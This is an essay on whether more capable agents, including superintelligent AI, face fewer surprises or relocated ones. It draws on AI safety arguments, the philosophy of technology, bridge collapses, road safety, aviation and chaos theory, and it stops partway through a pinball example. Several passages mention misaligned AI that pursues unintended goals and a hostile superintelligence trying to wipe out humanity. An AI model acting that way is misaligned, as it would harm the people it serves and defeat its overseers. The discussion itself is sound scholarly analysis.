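# Whether greater capability shrinks or relocates the frontier of unforeseeable consequences

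## What does it mean for the unforeseeable to shrink or to move?

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on the results it expects. People are agents, and so, in a sense, are companies, armies and some AI systems. None of them foresees all the consequences of its actions. It is an open question whether unexpected consequences become rarer as an agent becomes more capable, and there are two main answers. One is that they do, because a more capable agent predicts better. The other is that surprises turn up in new places, because a more capable agent also acts on a larger scale and tries things nobody has tried before. Much of the recent argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, but the same question applies to a drug company or to a civilisation that has learned to split the atom.

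### Terms

Capability is how well an agent predicts, plans and brings about outcomes across many tasks. Scope of action is the range of things the agent can do and does, in both scale and novelty. A farmer widens it by planting ten times as many fields or by planting a crop that nobody has grown in that soil. Foresight is the range of consequences the agent can reliably predict before it acts. The frontier of the unforeseeable is the limit of foresight, beyond which the agent's actions have consequences it cannot reliably predict.

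The reliability of an agent's models depends a lot on checking. Conditions are tested if someone has compared the models with what happened under those conditions. An engineer's formulas for a steel bridge have passed that check for certain spans, loads and winds. The formulas may still hold for a span three times as long, but that length is untested until someone builds the bridge.

An agent is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is weaker than foresight, because a calibrated agent may be very ignorant as long as it has an accurate idea of how ignorant it is. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, points out that if a chess position has twenty legal moves, an onlooker who gives each move a 5% chance is bound to be calibrated. Yet that onlooker knows almost nothing about what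 the player will do.

Accidents also differ from intended harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by who has bad intent. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. An accident is roughly what the paper calls a mistake, but the paper's definition covers only short sequences of outputs that do harm directly, and slow damage from a project of several years ought to count too. A misaligned agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users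 did not intend, can have accidents just as a well-meaning one can, so the question does not depend on whether the agent's goals are good.

A consequence is a surprise if the agent gave it far too low a probability or never considered it. When a surgeon knows that one patient in a hundred dies of a certain operation, a patient's death is an accident but not a surprise, so it does not count as unforeseeable.

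### The two views

The competence view is that a sufficiently capable agent foresees or avoids serious accidents. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Foresight widens as capability rises, and in the end it covers nearly everything the agent has reason to do.
2. Where foresight runs out, a sufficiently capable agent knows that it has run out, because the agent is calibrated even in untested conditions.
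3. An agent that knows it cannot predict the result of a dangerous action leaves the action alone, or first makes it safe, for instance by trying it on a small scale.
4. Therefore the probability of a serious accident becomes negligible once the agent is capable enough.

The relocation view starts from the other thing that capability brings:

1. Scope of action widens as capability rises. The agent does more, on a larger scale, and more of what it does is new.
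2. Reliable prediction depends on tested conditions, and harder thinking can replace the test only in part.
3. Scope of action grows at least as fast as foresight.
4. The agent takes some of the actions that lie beyond its foresight, and some of the resulting surprises are serious.
5. Therefore serious surprises persist however capable the agent becomes, though they happen in new places.

Both sides accept that prediction improves, and both would expect fewer accidents if the list of actions stayed fixed. But better prediction alone does little to support the competence view. An agent with enormous foresight will still have accidents if it regularly acts a little beyond what it can foresee, so the argument also needs calibration and restraint.

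The clearest advocate of the relocation view is Juggins (2025), whose LessWrong essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that even a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe through incompetence. The incompetence gap is the distance between what an AI system attempts and what it does reliably. Juggins expects this gap at every level of capability because knowing facts is different from knowing how to do something. Juggins grants that facts reduce the number of failures it takes to learn a skill. But people get most of their theoretical knowledge by trying things and recording what happened, and a system that attempts something radically new has no such record. A superintelligence might therefore kill everyone by mishandling some very advanced physics. Juggins sees this danger as additional to that of a hostile AI. Incompetence might spoil a hostile AI's plan to wipe out humanity,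 but only for a while, because the task would soon be well within a superintelligence's abilities.

Perhaps the boldest statement of the competence view is a comment on Juggins's essay. The commenter agrees that early systems may be good engineers and bad strategists, but expects mistakes to disappear almost completely above some extreme level of superintelligence. A very capable agent would fit a simulation of atoms to its data, use that to build a simulation of molecules that takes less compute, and continue up through cells and people to the whole world. Because millions of identical parts share the same few parameters, the agent would need far less data than it would to fit a model to the world directly. The commenter acknowledges that this assumes the world has the same shape as the simulation. One exception is that an agent cannot simulate a mind smarter than itself without building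 one. On this account, the relocation view could be right about the first superintelligences but wrong about later ones.

Another commenter argues that existing data already contain a lot of unused know-how, and that the problems a dangerous AI needs to solve may not be very hard. A human might solve them with a thousand years of thought and then a hundred simultaneous first attempts, only one of which has to succeed. This is a fair argument about whether an AI could reach a goal, but it applies poorly to accidents, because one attempt can do something irreversible even if the other ninety-nine are harmless.

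Shah and colleagues hold a moderate form of the competence view. They think severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works where there is no adversary. They argue that testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They add that such harm is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is so high. They list four remedies: more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that verify an action before it goes ahead, and deployment in stages. Only the first relies on the agent getting better. The others restrict what it does or check it from outside, so the reassurance depends on somebody limiting what the agent can do.

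Their estimate also extends only to systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, and they say a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. Juggins would say something close to that, but Shah and colleagues expect progress in steps small enough to test along the way.

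The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to the competence view in his book *Superintelligence*, where he predicts that a superintelligence would all but eliminate the risks from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. This prediction covers only natural risks, and an agent could deflect every asteroid and still wreck the planet with a machine it built. The computer scientist Davis (2014) quotes the passage in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* to dispute it. He doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no corresponding mastery. If Davis is right, both views become less interesting, because foresight would stall earlier than Bostrom supposes, but so would the scope of action.

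### Rate, number and harm

People who argue about whether capable agents are safer often have different quantities in mind. Total harm from surprises is a product:

total harm = number of actions × surprises per action × harm per surprise

Better prediction lowers the number of surprises per action. It doesn't directly affect the other two factors, and a wider scope of action raises both. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

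| | Actions | Surprises per action | Surprises | Harm per surprise | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable agent | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| More capable agent | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| More capable agent, break-even rate | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The more capable agent causes surprises at a hundredth of the less capable agent's rate, but the total harm is a hundred times greater. Someone who looks at the rate will call the more capable agent much safer, while someone who looks at the total harm will call it much more dangerous, and both are using correct figures. The number of surprises is the same for both agents, so the whole increase in harm comes from each surprise being more harmful.

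The harm stays level only if the rate falls in proportion to the rise in the product of the other two factors. Here it would have to fall ten-thousandfold, to one in a million. Even then, the same average harm would be distributed differently. The less capable agent causes about ten small losses, which people notice and can learn from. If its surprises are independent of one another, the agent at the break-even rate causes none about nine times in ten, so an observer would usually see a spotless record. The rest of the time, it causes a loss of 100 units or more.

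Averages are a poor guide if some losses are permanent. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, warned that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. If so, the relevant measure is the probability of at least one such failure over the system's lifetime. They also predicted that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious. Frequency here means the number of failures in a given period, which can rise because people use AI more, even as the failure rate per action falls.

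The relocation view requires surprises that are serious as well as new, but it is unclear whether the harm per surprise grows with capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, gives three examples of such growth: a badly swung hammer hurts the person holding the nail, a car crash hurts the people in both cars, and a plane crash can kill hundreds. Nielsen (2025) makes the more general claim that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers, whether or not the system escapes control. But three chosen technologies do not establish a law, and many surprises at the edge of ability do little harm. One of Juggins's critics mentions Andrew Wiles, whose first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. Wiles was working at the very top of human ability, and his error hurt nobody.

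Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn the same worry into a formal argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point. Chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a bystander who gives her chalk makes things worse. Height stands for the power of an AI system, and chalk stands for safety measures. The premises are that some failure will occur, that a more powerful AI does more expected damage when it first fails, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful. The argument is about safety work, and it counts deliberate harm by the AI as a failure, so its conclusion goes well beyond accidents. But their response to the optimist fits the arithmetic above exactly. They say that making disasters rarer doesn't answer the argument, because it only delays the first disaster until it is bigger, so the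 optimist has to show that safety improves faster than danger grows.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, partly because of a "perfection barrier". In darts, hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. If they are right, each further cut in the rate of surprises takes more effort than the last, while the harm per surprise grows without special effort. However, darts are only an analogy, and they give no measurements. One would have to check case by case whether the rate of surprises hits such a barrier in practice.

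### Whose surprise?

A capable agent's behaviour may surprise everyone who watches it without surprising the agent. Yudkowsky calls the watcher's position Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

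The standard case is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers could not, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it often would. Yudkowsky contrasts it with an invented player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an onlooker would have given to Deep Blue's moves. The onlooker has the same expectations about each move from either player, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because an unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something good, while one from RandomBlue is just bad luck. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday version, in which a passenger cannot guess which turns a friend will take through an unfamiliar city but is quite sure of reaching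 the airport.

The onlooker grows more confident of the result as the player grows stronger, but this confidence comes from success in tested conditions. Chess has fixed and fully known rules, and the friend is driving on roads that the friend knows. Using these examples to support the competence view for a superintelligence doing something unprecedented would assume that its competence carries over, which is the point in dispute.

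So the competence view and the relocation view disagree about what surprises the agent itself, not about brilliant moves that surprise only observers. Observers matter because they might catch an error before it does damage, though Juggins doubts that humans could recognise a superintelligence's errors at all. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board still knows that the program will not reach out and upset the board. That certainty comes from the program's narrow scope of action, and it goes away as the scope widens.

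### The premises in dispute

The premise that foresight keeps widening may be wrong. Some things may be hard for any agent to predict, so a large gain in skill would give only a little more warning. The premise that scope widens with foresight is also incomplete, because an agent that can do unprecedented things won't necessarily choose to do them. The claim that a better search for plans finds stranger plans needs its own argument. A related worry is that an agent that picks the best-looking of many plans will tend to pick one whose value its model has overestimated.

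Juggins and the commenters disagree most directly over whether reasoning can replace experiment. Even a very good simulation has a further difficulty if the agent's own actions and forecasts change the world it has simulated. The competence side can answer some of these objections, because an agent may not need to predict an experiment in detail if it can show that the worst outcome is tolerable, or that the same experiment has already happened many times in nature without disaster.

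Knowing the limits of its foresight does not guarantee that an agent will show restraint, since it might act anyway if the prize is large or a rival is close behind. If the number of unprecedented and dangerous actions is finite, a capable agent might eventually try them all or learn to avoid the rest, in which case unforeseen consequences would move for a time and then shrink.

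## Has human power to act outgrown human foresight?

Humanity has become far more capable over the past few centuries, so its history is the longest available test of the competence and relocation views. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that foresight had fallen behind power, and that this changed what people owe one another.

### Jonas's argument

Jonas begins with a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. People plough the earth and net the sea, yet the earth never tires and the sea stays full. In that world, most effects of an action came soon and fell on people nearby. Nobody blamed a person for the remote results of a well-meant and well-considered act. Jonas thinks modern technology has ended this arrangement, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

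1. Modern technology spreads the effects of action across the planet and far into the future, and some of them are irreversible.
2. The effects accumulate. Later people act in a world that earlier actions have altered, so they keep meeting situations without precedent, where experience is no guide.
3. The knowledge that predicts consequences falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power.
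4. People have a duty to know as much about the consequences as the scale of their power demands.
5. Where they cannot know, their ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

The first three steps are empirical and the last two are moral. The claim about reach is well supported, since carbon dioxide from one country's power stations warms every other country. The contrast with the past is a little exaggerated, because irrigation in ancient Mesopotamia ruined farmland with salt. Jonas partly allows for this when he says that human inroads into nature looked superficial to the people who made them.

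Jonas's claim about unprecedented situations is too strong as it stands. Every new bridge crosses a gap that no bridge has crossed before, but the old formulas still work if the new conditions resemble the tested ones in relevant ways. Past experience becomes unreliable only when something relevant has changed, and Jonas doesn't explain how to tell when it has.

Most of the argument depends on prediction lagging behind power, which Jonas asserts but does not measure. He might mean only that people cannot foresee everything they cause, which has always been true. The relocation view requires a stronger claim, that foresight grows no faster than the scope of action. A review of Jonas's later book in the Claremont Review of Books gives a very strong version, in which the power to act grows exponentially while the power to anticipate the results tends to shrink. It is hard to believe that foresight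 has shrunk outright, since doctors and engineers can predict much more than they could in 1900. It is more plausible that people now foresee a smaller share of what they cause.

Jonas also argues that people use new power instead of keeping it in reserve because technology creates an artificial environment that takes constant invention to run, and because each success brings rewards that encourage the next attempt. The effects that worry him come from everyone's actions together, so they can occur without any individual being reckless.

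Jonas's later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, turned the call for restraint into a method that gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. As the Claremont review explains, he wanted people to picture possible disasters vividly enough to be moved by them, a practice he called the heuristics of fear, and never to gamble with the existence of humanity. He added that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well, since they raised the alarm to prevent the disaster. That seems fair, but it makes the method hard to check, because no disaster follows either a successful warning or a mistaken one. The rule also gives little help when inaction is dangerous too. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn coal for longer, in which case both choices have bad forecasts.

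### Imagination and the size of the Earth

In his 1957 essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, the philosopher Günther Anders had described a different gap, arguing that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. He wrote that a person can at best repent of one killing and picture perhaps ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. He called this mismatch the Promethean gap. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* explains that the term also covered gaps between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience.

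A weapons planner could estimate a death toll accurately and still feel almost nothing about it, so better prediction would not close this gap. Anders therefore describes a failure of restraint more than of foresight. His argument counts against the competence view's assumption that an agent that understands a danger will hold back, at least for humans.

Anders also denied that nuclear tests were experiments, because he thought an experiment has to stay within the laboratory. Fallout from the tests had contaminated Japanese fishermen and might harm the health of people not yet born. His definition is narrower than the usual one, but he identified a real difficulty. If the effects of an action can be learned only by carrying it out at full scale, the agent cannot learn them without also suffering them.

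John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that the trouble was the Earth's finite size. He observed that faster machines and communications had mostly let people do larger things in the same time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. Expansion into new territory had relieved the strain, but by the 1950s a single operation could affect much of the globe, and there was nowhere left to expand. The argument concerns how much harm each surprise can do, since an error could now ruin a continent instead of a valley.

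Von Neumann was fairly optimistic about foresight. He thought scientists would soon understand the atmosphere well enough to predict the results of deliberately changing the climate, for instance by spreading coloured matter on ice fields to melt them. He expected people to start making such changes within a few decades, and he thought energy might be free by then. Neither has happened in seventy years. But he also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world, and that measures taken in the Arctic could alter the weather in temperate countries. Von Neumann, whose contemporaries credited him with the world's greatest mind, did well at predicting which effects would be global and badly at predicting which technologies would arrive. This is only one essay, but it shows that a very able forecaster can be wrong about what people will do next.

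Von Neumann rejected a ban on the dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate for long, and that a ban would need worldwide enforcement by an authority so strong that its existence would mean the political problem was already solved. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces his conclusion that only relative safety is possible and that it depends on intelligent day-to-day judgement.

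### The Collingridge dilemma

Day-to-day judgement works only if people can still change course once they see trouble. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often cannot. While a technology is new, people can alter it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive.

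Leaded petrol fits the pattern. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Oil companies and carmakers then spent half a century building their products around it, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. But ignorance was only part of the problem, because public health scientists warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, when change was still easy, and the industry went ahead anyway.

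Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised people to choose technologies whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct. This advice is less restrictive than Jonas's because it allows people to act without knowing the consequences, so long as they can reverse the action.

The severity of the dilemma depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible and how quickly people become dependent. A more capable society may detect harm sooner, but it also builds and sells things sooner, so greater capability may not make the dilemma easier.

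### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that too much caution makes people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. He preferred anticipation for dangers that people understand well and resilience for everything else.

He starts from the observation that the same things usually bring both benefit and danger. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few. A rule against trying anything until someone has shown it to be harmless will block many things that would have saved lives, and nobody will notice the people who die for lack of them. It will also prevent the small failures from which people learn where the large dangers are. Because most predicted disasters never happen, a society that prepares for each of them spends its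 resources on the wrong ones.

Wildavsky values wealth because it helps people cope with dangers that nobody predicted. A rich society can direct money, hospitals and trained people to whatever trouble arises. In 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile that year released hundreds of times as much energy but killed about 500. Chile was far richer, though it also had strict building codes, so anticipation explains some of the difference. Chile had learned to anticipate through trial and error, writing those codes after earlier earthquakes.

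However, the political philosopher Robert Goodin, whose objection Wildavsky discusses, argued that trial and error suits only cases where the errors will be small, and that nuclear power might not be one of them. Wildavsky's preference for many small and scattered trials partly answers this objection, but it does not help with a technology that cannot be tried on a small scale. If von Neumann was right that the Earth is becoming too small for modern technology, there are more such technologies than there used to be.

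The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general case for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he holds that problems are inevitable but soluble. He argues that someone with the right knowledge can make any physical change that the laws of nature permit, because anything that permanently prevented it would itself be a law of nature. So every evil that the laws of nature allow people to remove persists only because they do not yet know how to remove it. Slowing the growth of knowledge is therefore dangerous in his view, because a society that stops learning will sooner or later meet a problem, such as a plague or a change in climate, that it lacks the knowledge to survive.

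Deutsch is an optimist with a low opinion of foresight. Following Karl Popper, he argues that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, because predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it. So nobody can foresee all the consequences of a civilisation that keeps discovering things, however clever its members are. To that extent Deutsch agrees with the relocation view, but it worries him less because he thinks people can deal with each problem as it arises.

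The argument is weakest on timing, because a problem that is soluble in principle may still kill everyone before anyone solves it. Deutsch accepts this, which is why he wants knowledge to grow faster. But faster growth also brings the next dangerous discovery closer, and models of long-run civilisational risk differ on which effect is larger.

### Bridges

Large bridges are a good test of whether success extends foresight, because engineers have long had workable theories of them and a collapse is hard to hide. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes the pattern they found in a handful of prominent collapses. In each, engineers had followed the accepted method for a well-established type of bridge, but the method left out a factor that hardly mattered in the early examples and became decisive as the bridges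 grew.

| Collapse | Type of bridge | The neglected factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Trussed cast-iron girder | Sideways buckling and twisting of the beams |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Force of the wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of members under compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Movement of the deck in wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Small flaws in shape and stresses left by welding |

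The engineer and historian Henry Petroski adds in *Success Through Failure* that success made the designers bolder, and he describes the earlier bridges that led to Tacoma Narrows. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied suspension bridges that the wind destroyed, so he used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables. His bridges stood, and over the next fifty years other engineers took them as evidence that suspension bridges were safe and removed the protections one at a time. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stays. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 opened without a stiffening truss, although its main span of 3,500 feet was nearly double the previous record.

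The George Washington Bridge succeeded because it was too heavy for the wind to move much. Its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, by Brady's figures, while the deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000. The Tacoma bridge was also more than twice as slender, measured by length against width. The earlier bridge had shown that a heavy bridge could do without a truss, and the designers at Tacoma followed its example by leaving out the truss, even though their bridge was far lighter. It heaved up and down for four months, and drivers came to enjoy the ride. Then it began to twist, and it collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

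There had been warnings. Several suspension bridges of the late 1930s moved in the wind, and Sibly and Walker described the oscillations of the Thousand Islands Bridge as potentially destructive. There were also doubts before the Dee Bridge fell. Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked that kind of girder and virtually admitted that he had passed the bridge because so many others like it seemed to be fine. In both cases people could have known more than they did, but their record of success made it seem unnecessary to look.

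The five cases do not fit equally well, because ordinary carelessness explains much of the Tay Bridge and Quebec failures. The Tay Bridge was very long, but none of its individual spans went beyond what engineers had already built, and the head of the inquiry blamed bad design, construction and maintenance. At Quebec, the chief consulting engineer never visited the site.

The dates in the table are about thirty years apart, but this interval has attracted more attention than it deserves, because the prediction based on it was loose enough to fit very different events. Sibly and Walker raised the interval for discussion and suggested that one generation of engineers may fail to teach the next the limits of its methods. Petroski extended the series and predicted a major failure around 2000, most probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. No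 such bridge fell. He then counted two footbridges that swayed alarmingly when they opened, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. In 2007 he told Discover that a collapse in Minneapolis might still fit the pattern, though he later ruled it out because the cause was undersized steel plates.

The footbridges support the proposed mechanism better than the proposed timing. Designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but ignored the small sideways force, which had never caused trouble. On these longer, lighter spans, that sideways force made the deck sway. Walkers then fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, but that was the wrong test. Professionals with powerful computers failed to foresee the problem, which arose just outside tested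 conditions.

Dirk Proske, a structural engineer, examined the thirty-year cycle in TU Dresden's *29. Dresdner Brückenbausymposium* (2019) and found some indications of it but no clear proof. The age distribution of American civil engineers showed a weak wave of 25 to 30 years, which would fit the generational explanation, but German graduate numbers followed a shorter cycle. He also noted that the theory rests on a few collapses chosen from very many, and that insufficient knowledge is a minor cause in most surveys.

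The overall record of bridge collapses favours the competence view. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, reports that the collapse rate has fallen by a factor of nearly five per century since the nineteenth century. Lack of knowledge accounted for more than half of collapses before 1900 and accounts for almost none today. The main cause is now water, as in July 2021, when floods in Germany destroyed at least 62 bridges. But almost all bridges repeat designs that engineers understand, so the average is a poor guide to the risk of the few new designs. Proske expects further problems with these, including hazards from new materials and digital methods. He mentions the collapse of the wooden Tretten bridge in Norway, after which the authorities closed 14 other wooden bridges as a precaution.

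Some engineers think this is as it should be, because preventing every structural failure would mean spending too much on caution, Petroski reports in a 2006 paper for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC). If they are right, occasional surprises are partly a choice, because people could build only what they fully understand but prefer longer and cheaper bridges.

### Drivers and operators

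Economists have studied the same choice in drivers. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall. The rules of the 1960s required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that give way in a crash, and engineering studies implied that they should have cut deaths substantially. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. Fewer occupants died than he had estimated, but more pedestrians did. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, which later writers called risk compensation.

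Later evidence is against the idea that drivers always compensate fully for safety measures, which would make the measures pointless and the relocation view true of roads almost by definition. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use and deaths across American states as the states adopted seat belt laws at different times. They found that belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people. Over the longer run, American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, but the yearly total fell by only about a fifth because Americans drove roughly three and a half times as far. Extra travel therefore offset most of the safety gain, though few people would call driving farther reckless.

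People do compensate in some cases. In a 1980s study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes braked and accelerated harder than drivers without them, and had about as many accidents. Anti-lock brakes change how the car responds every day, so a driver can use them to go faster on a wet road, whereas a collapsible steering column does nothing noticeable until a crash. The road safety researcher James Hedlund (2000) generalized from cases like these that people compensate if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and nobody prevents them.

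Organisations often meet all of these conditions. The "law of stretched systems", which the organisational psychologist Larry Hirschhorn formulated and the engineer David Woods developed, holds that every system operates near its capacity. When an improvement creates slack, managers soon use it to demand more work at a faster pace. A common example comes from the Gulf War of 1991. Designers had meant much of the American forces' equipment to reduce the burden on its operators, but commanders used it to run more demanding operations.

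This would explain why the bridge builders kept removing Roebling's protections, since each one cost money and seemed to do nothing. But the "law" is a generalisation from case studies, and nobody has measured how much of a typical improvement organisations use up. Aviation is a large exception to its more pessimistic readings.

### Airliners

In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, nearly forty times lower. Deaths fell in total as well as per flight, even though passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2024. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, about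 one in six million. The figures vary a lot from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare. Two accidents in 2025, an Air India crash in Ahmedabad and a collision over the Potomac River in Washington, together killed more than 300 people.

Airlines could have used better engineering to make flights cheaper and riskier, and to some extent they tried. For decades, rules kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. As engines became more reliable, airlines wanted to save fuel by flying twin-engine jets across oceans. Regulators allowed some aircraft to fly up to two hours from an airport in 1985 and three hours in 1988, and today the limit for one Airbus model is more than six. Before each extension, the manufacturer and the airline had to show that the engines had a good enough record. The industry used a large part of its safety gain to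 fly farther from airports, and the death rate kept falling.

New aircraft behaviour still surprises engineers. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked from fatigue, and other manufacturers learned from the result. The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software to correct for this, but let it act on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. This closely resembles the pattern Sibly and Walker described, in which engineers keep extending a proven design until it fails.

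### Why some fields keep their gains

Aviation grew mainly through repetition. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of 1960 and do much the same job, so each of the forty million flights a year adds to the evidence about the next one. Record-breaking bridges grew in novelty. Each was a single trial in untested conditions, and its weakness might not appear for decades. Greater scale through repetition therefore improves foresight by widening the range of tested conditions, whereas novelty reduces it by going outside that range. This makes Jonas and the relocation view much more convincing about novelty than about scale.

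The aviation industry also learns from failures that hurt nobody. Pilots and airlines report near misses, investigators publish their findings, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. Bridge engineers in the 1930s also had near misses, when decks visibly moved, but nobody had the authority to stop the next design until someone had explained the movement. Road safety is somewhere in between, because regulators control cars quite tightly but drivers only loosely. Drivers seem to offset a safety improvement by taking more risks mostly when they can feel the improvement.

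So the fields that kept their gains also took on new risks, but no faster than the evidence allowed, and usually because outsiders made them wait. That method works only when failures are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. It helps little in the cases that worried Anders and von Neumann, where the first full-scale trial may do irreversible damage. An agent in those cases would need to foresee the danger, and how far ahead it could see depends on how quickly prediction improves with skill.

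## How much further ahead does a better predictor see?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no physically possible mind could come close to doing this. Some systems magnify small errors so quickly that even an enormous gain in intelligence or measurement lets a predictor see only a little further ahead.

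### Doubling errors

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, until they are about as large as the system allows. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error e₀, and the error doubles every d days. Then:

error after t days = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E. Setting the error equal to E and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

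horizon = d × log₂(E / e₀)

The doubling time depends on the system, so a cleverer forecaster can't change it just by thinking. The forecaster can reduce the initial error e₀, but each halving of e₀ adds only one doubling time to the horizon. A thousandfold reduction adds about ten, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If errors double every day, a thousandfold reduction gives about ten more days of warning, and the next ten days require another thousandfold reduction.

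How much further ahead a better measurement lets us predict depends on the system. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors grow about 2.7-fold in under a second when networks of neurons are chaotic. If the slow churning of the Earth's mantle is chaotic at all, the same growth there probably takes at least 100,000 years. A thousandfold better measurement would therefore add less than seven seconds of foresight for the neurons and several hundred thousand years for the mantle.

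The formula also assumes a perfect model, but the models used in real forecasts have errors. A more capable agent can reduce those errors, although ignorance of the underlying laws is a separate obstacle.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. Suppose two possible paths approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance x apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where the surface tilt differs by at least x/R. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least 2Lx/R apart, or 5x with these numbers.

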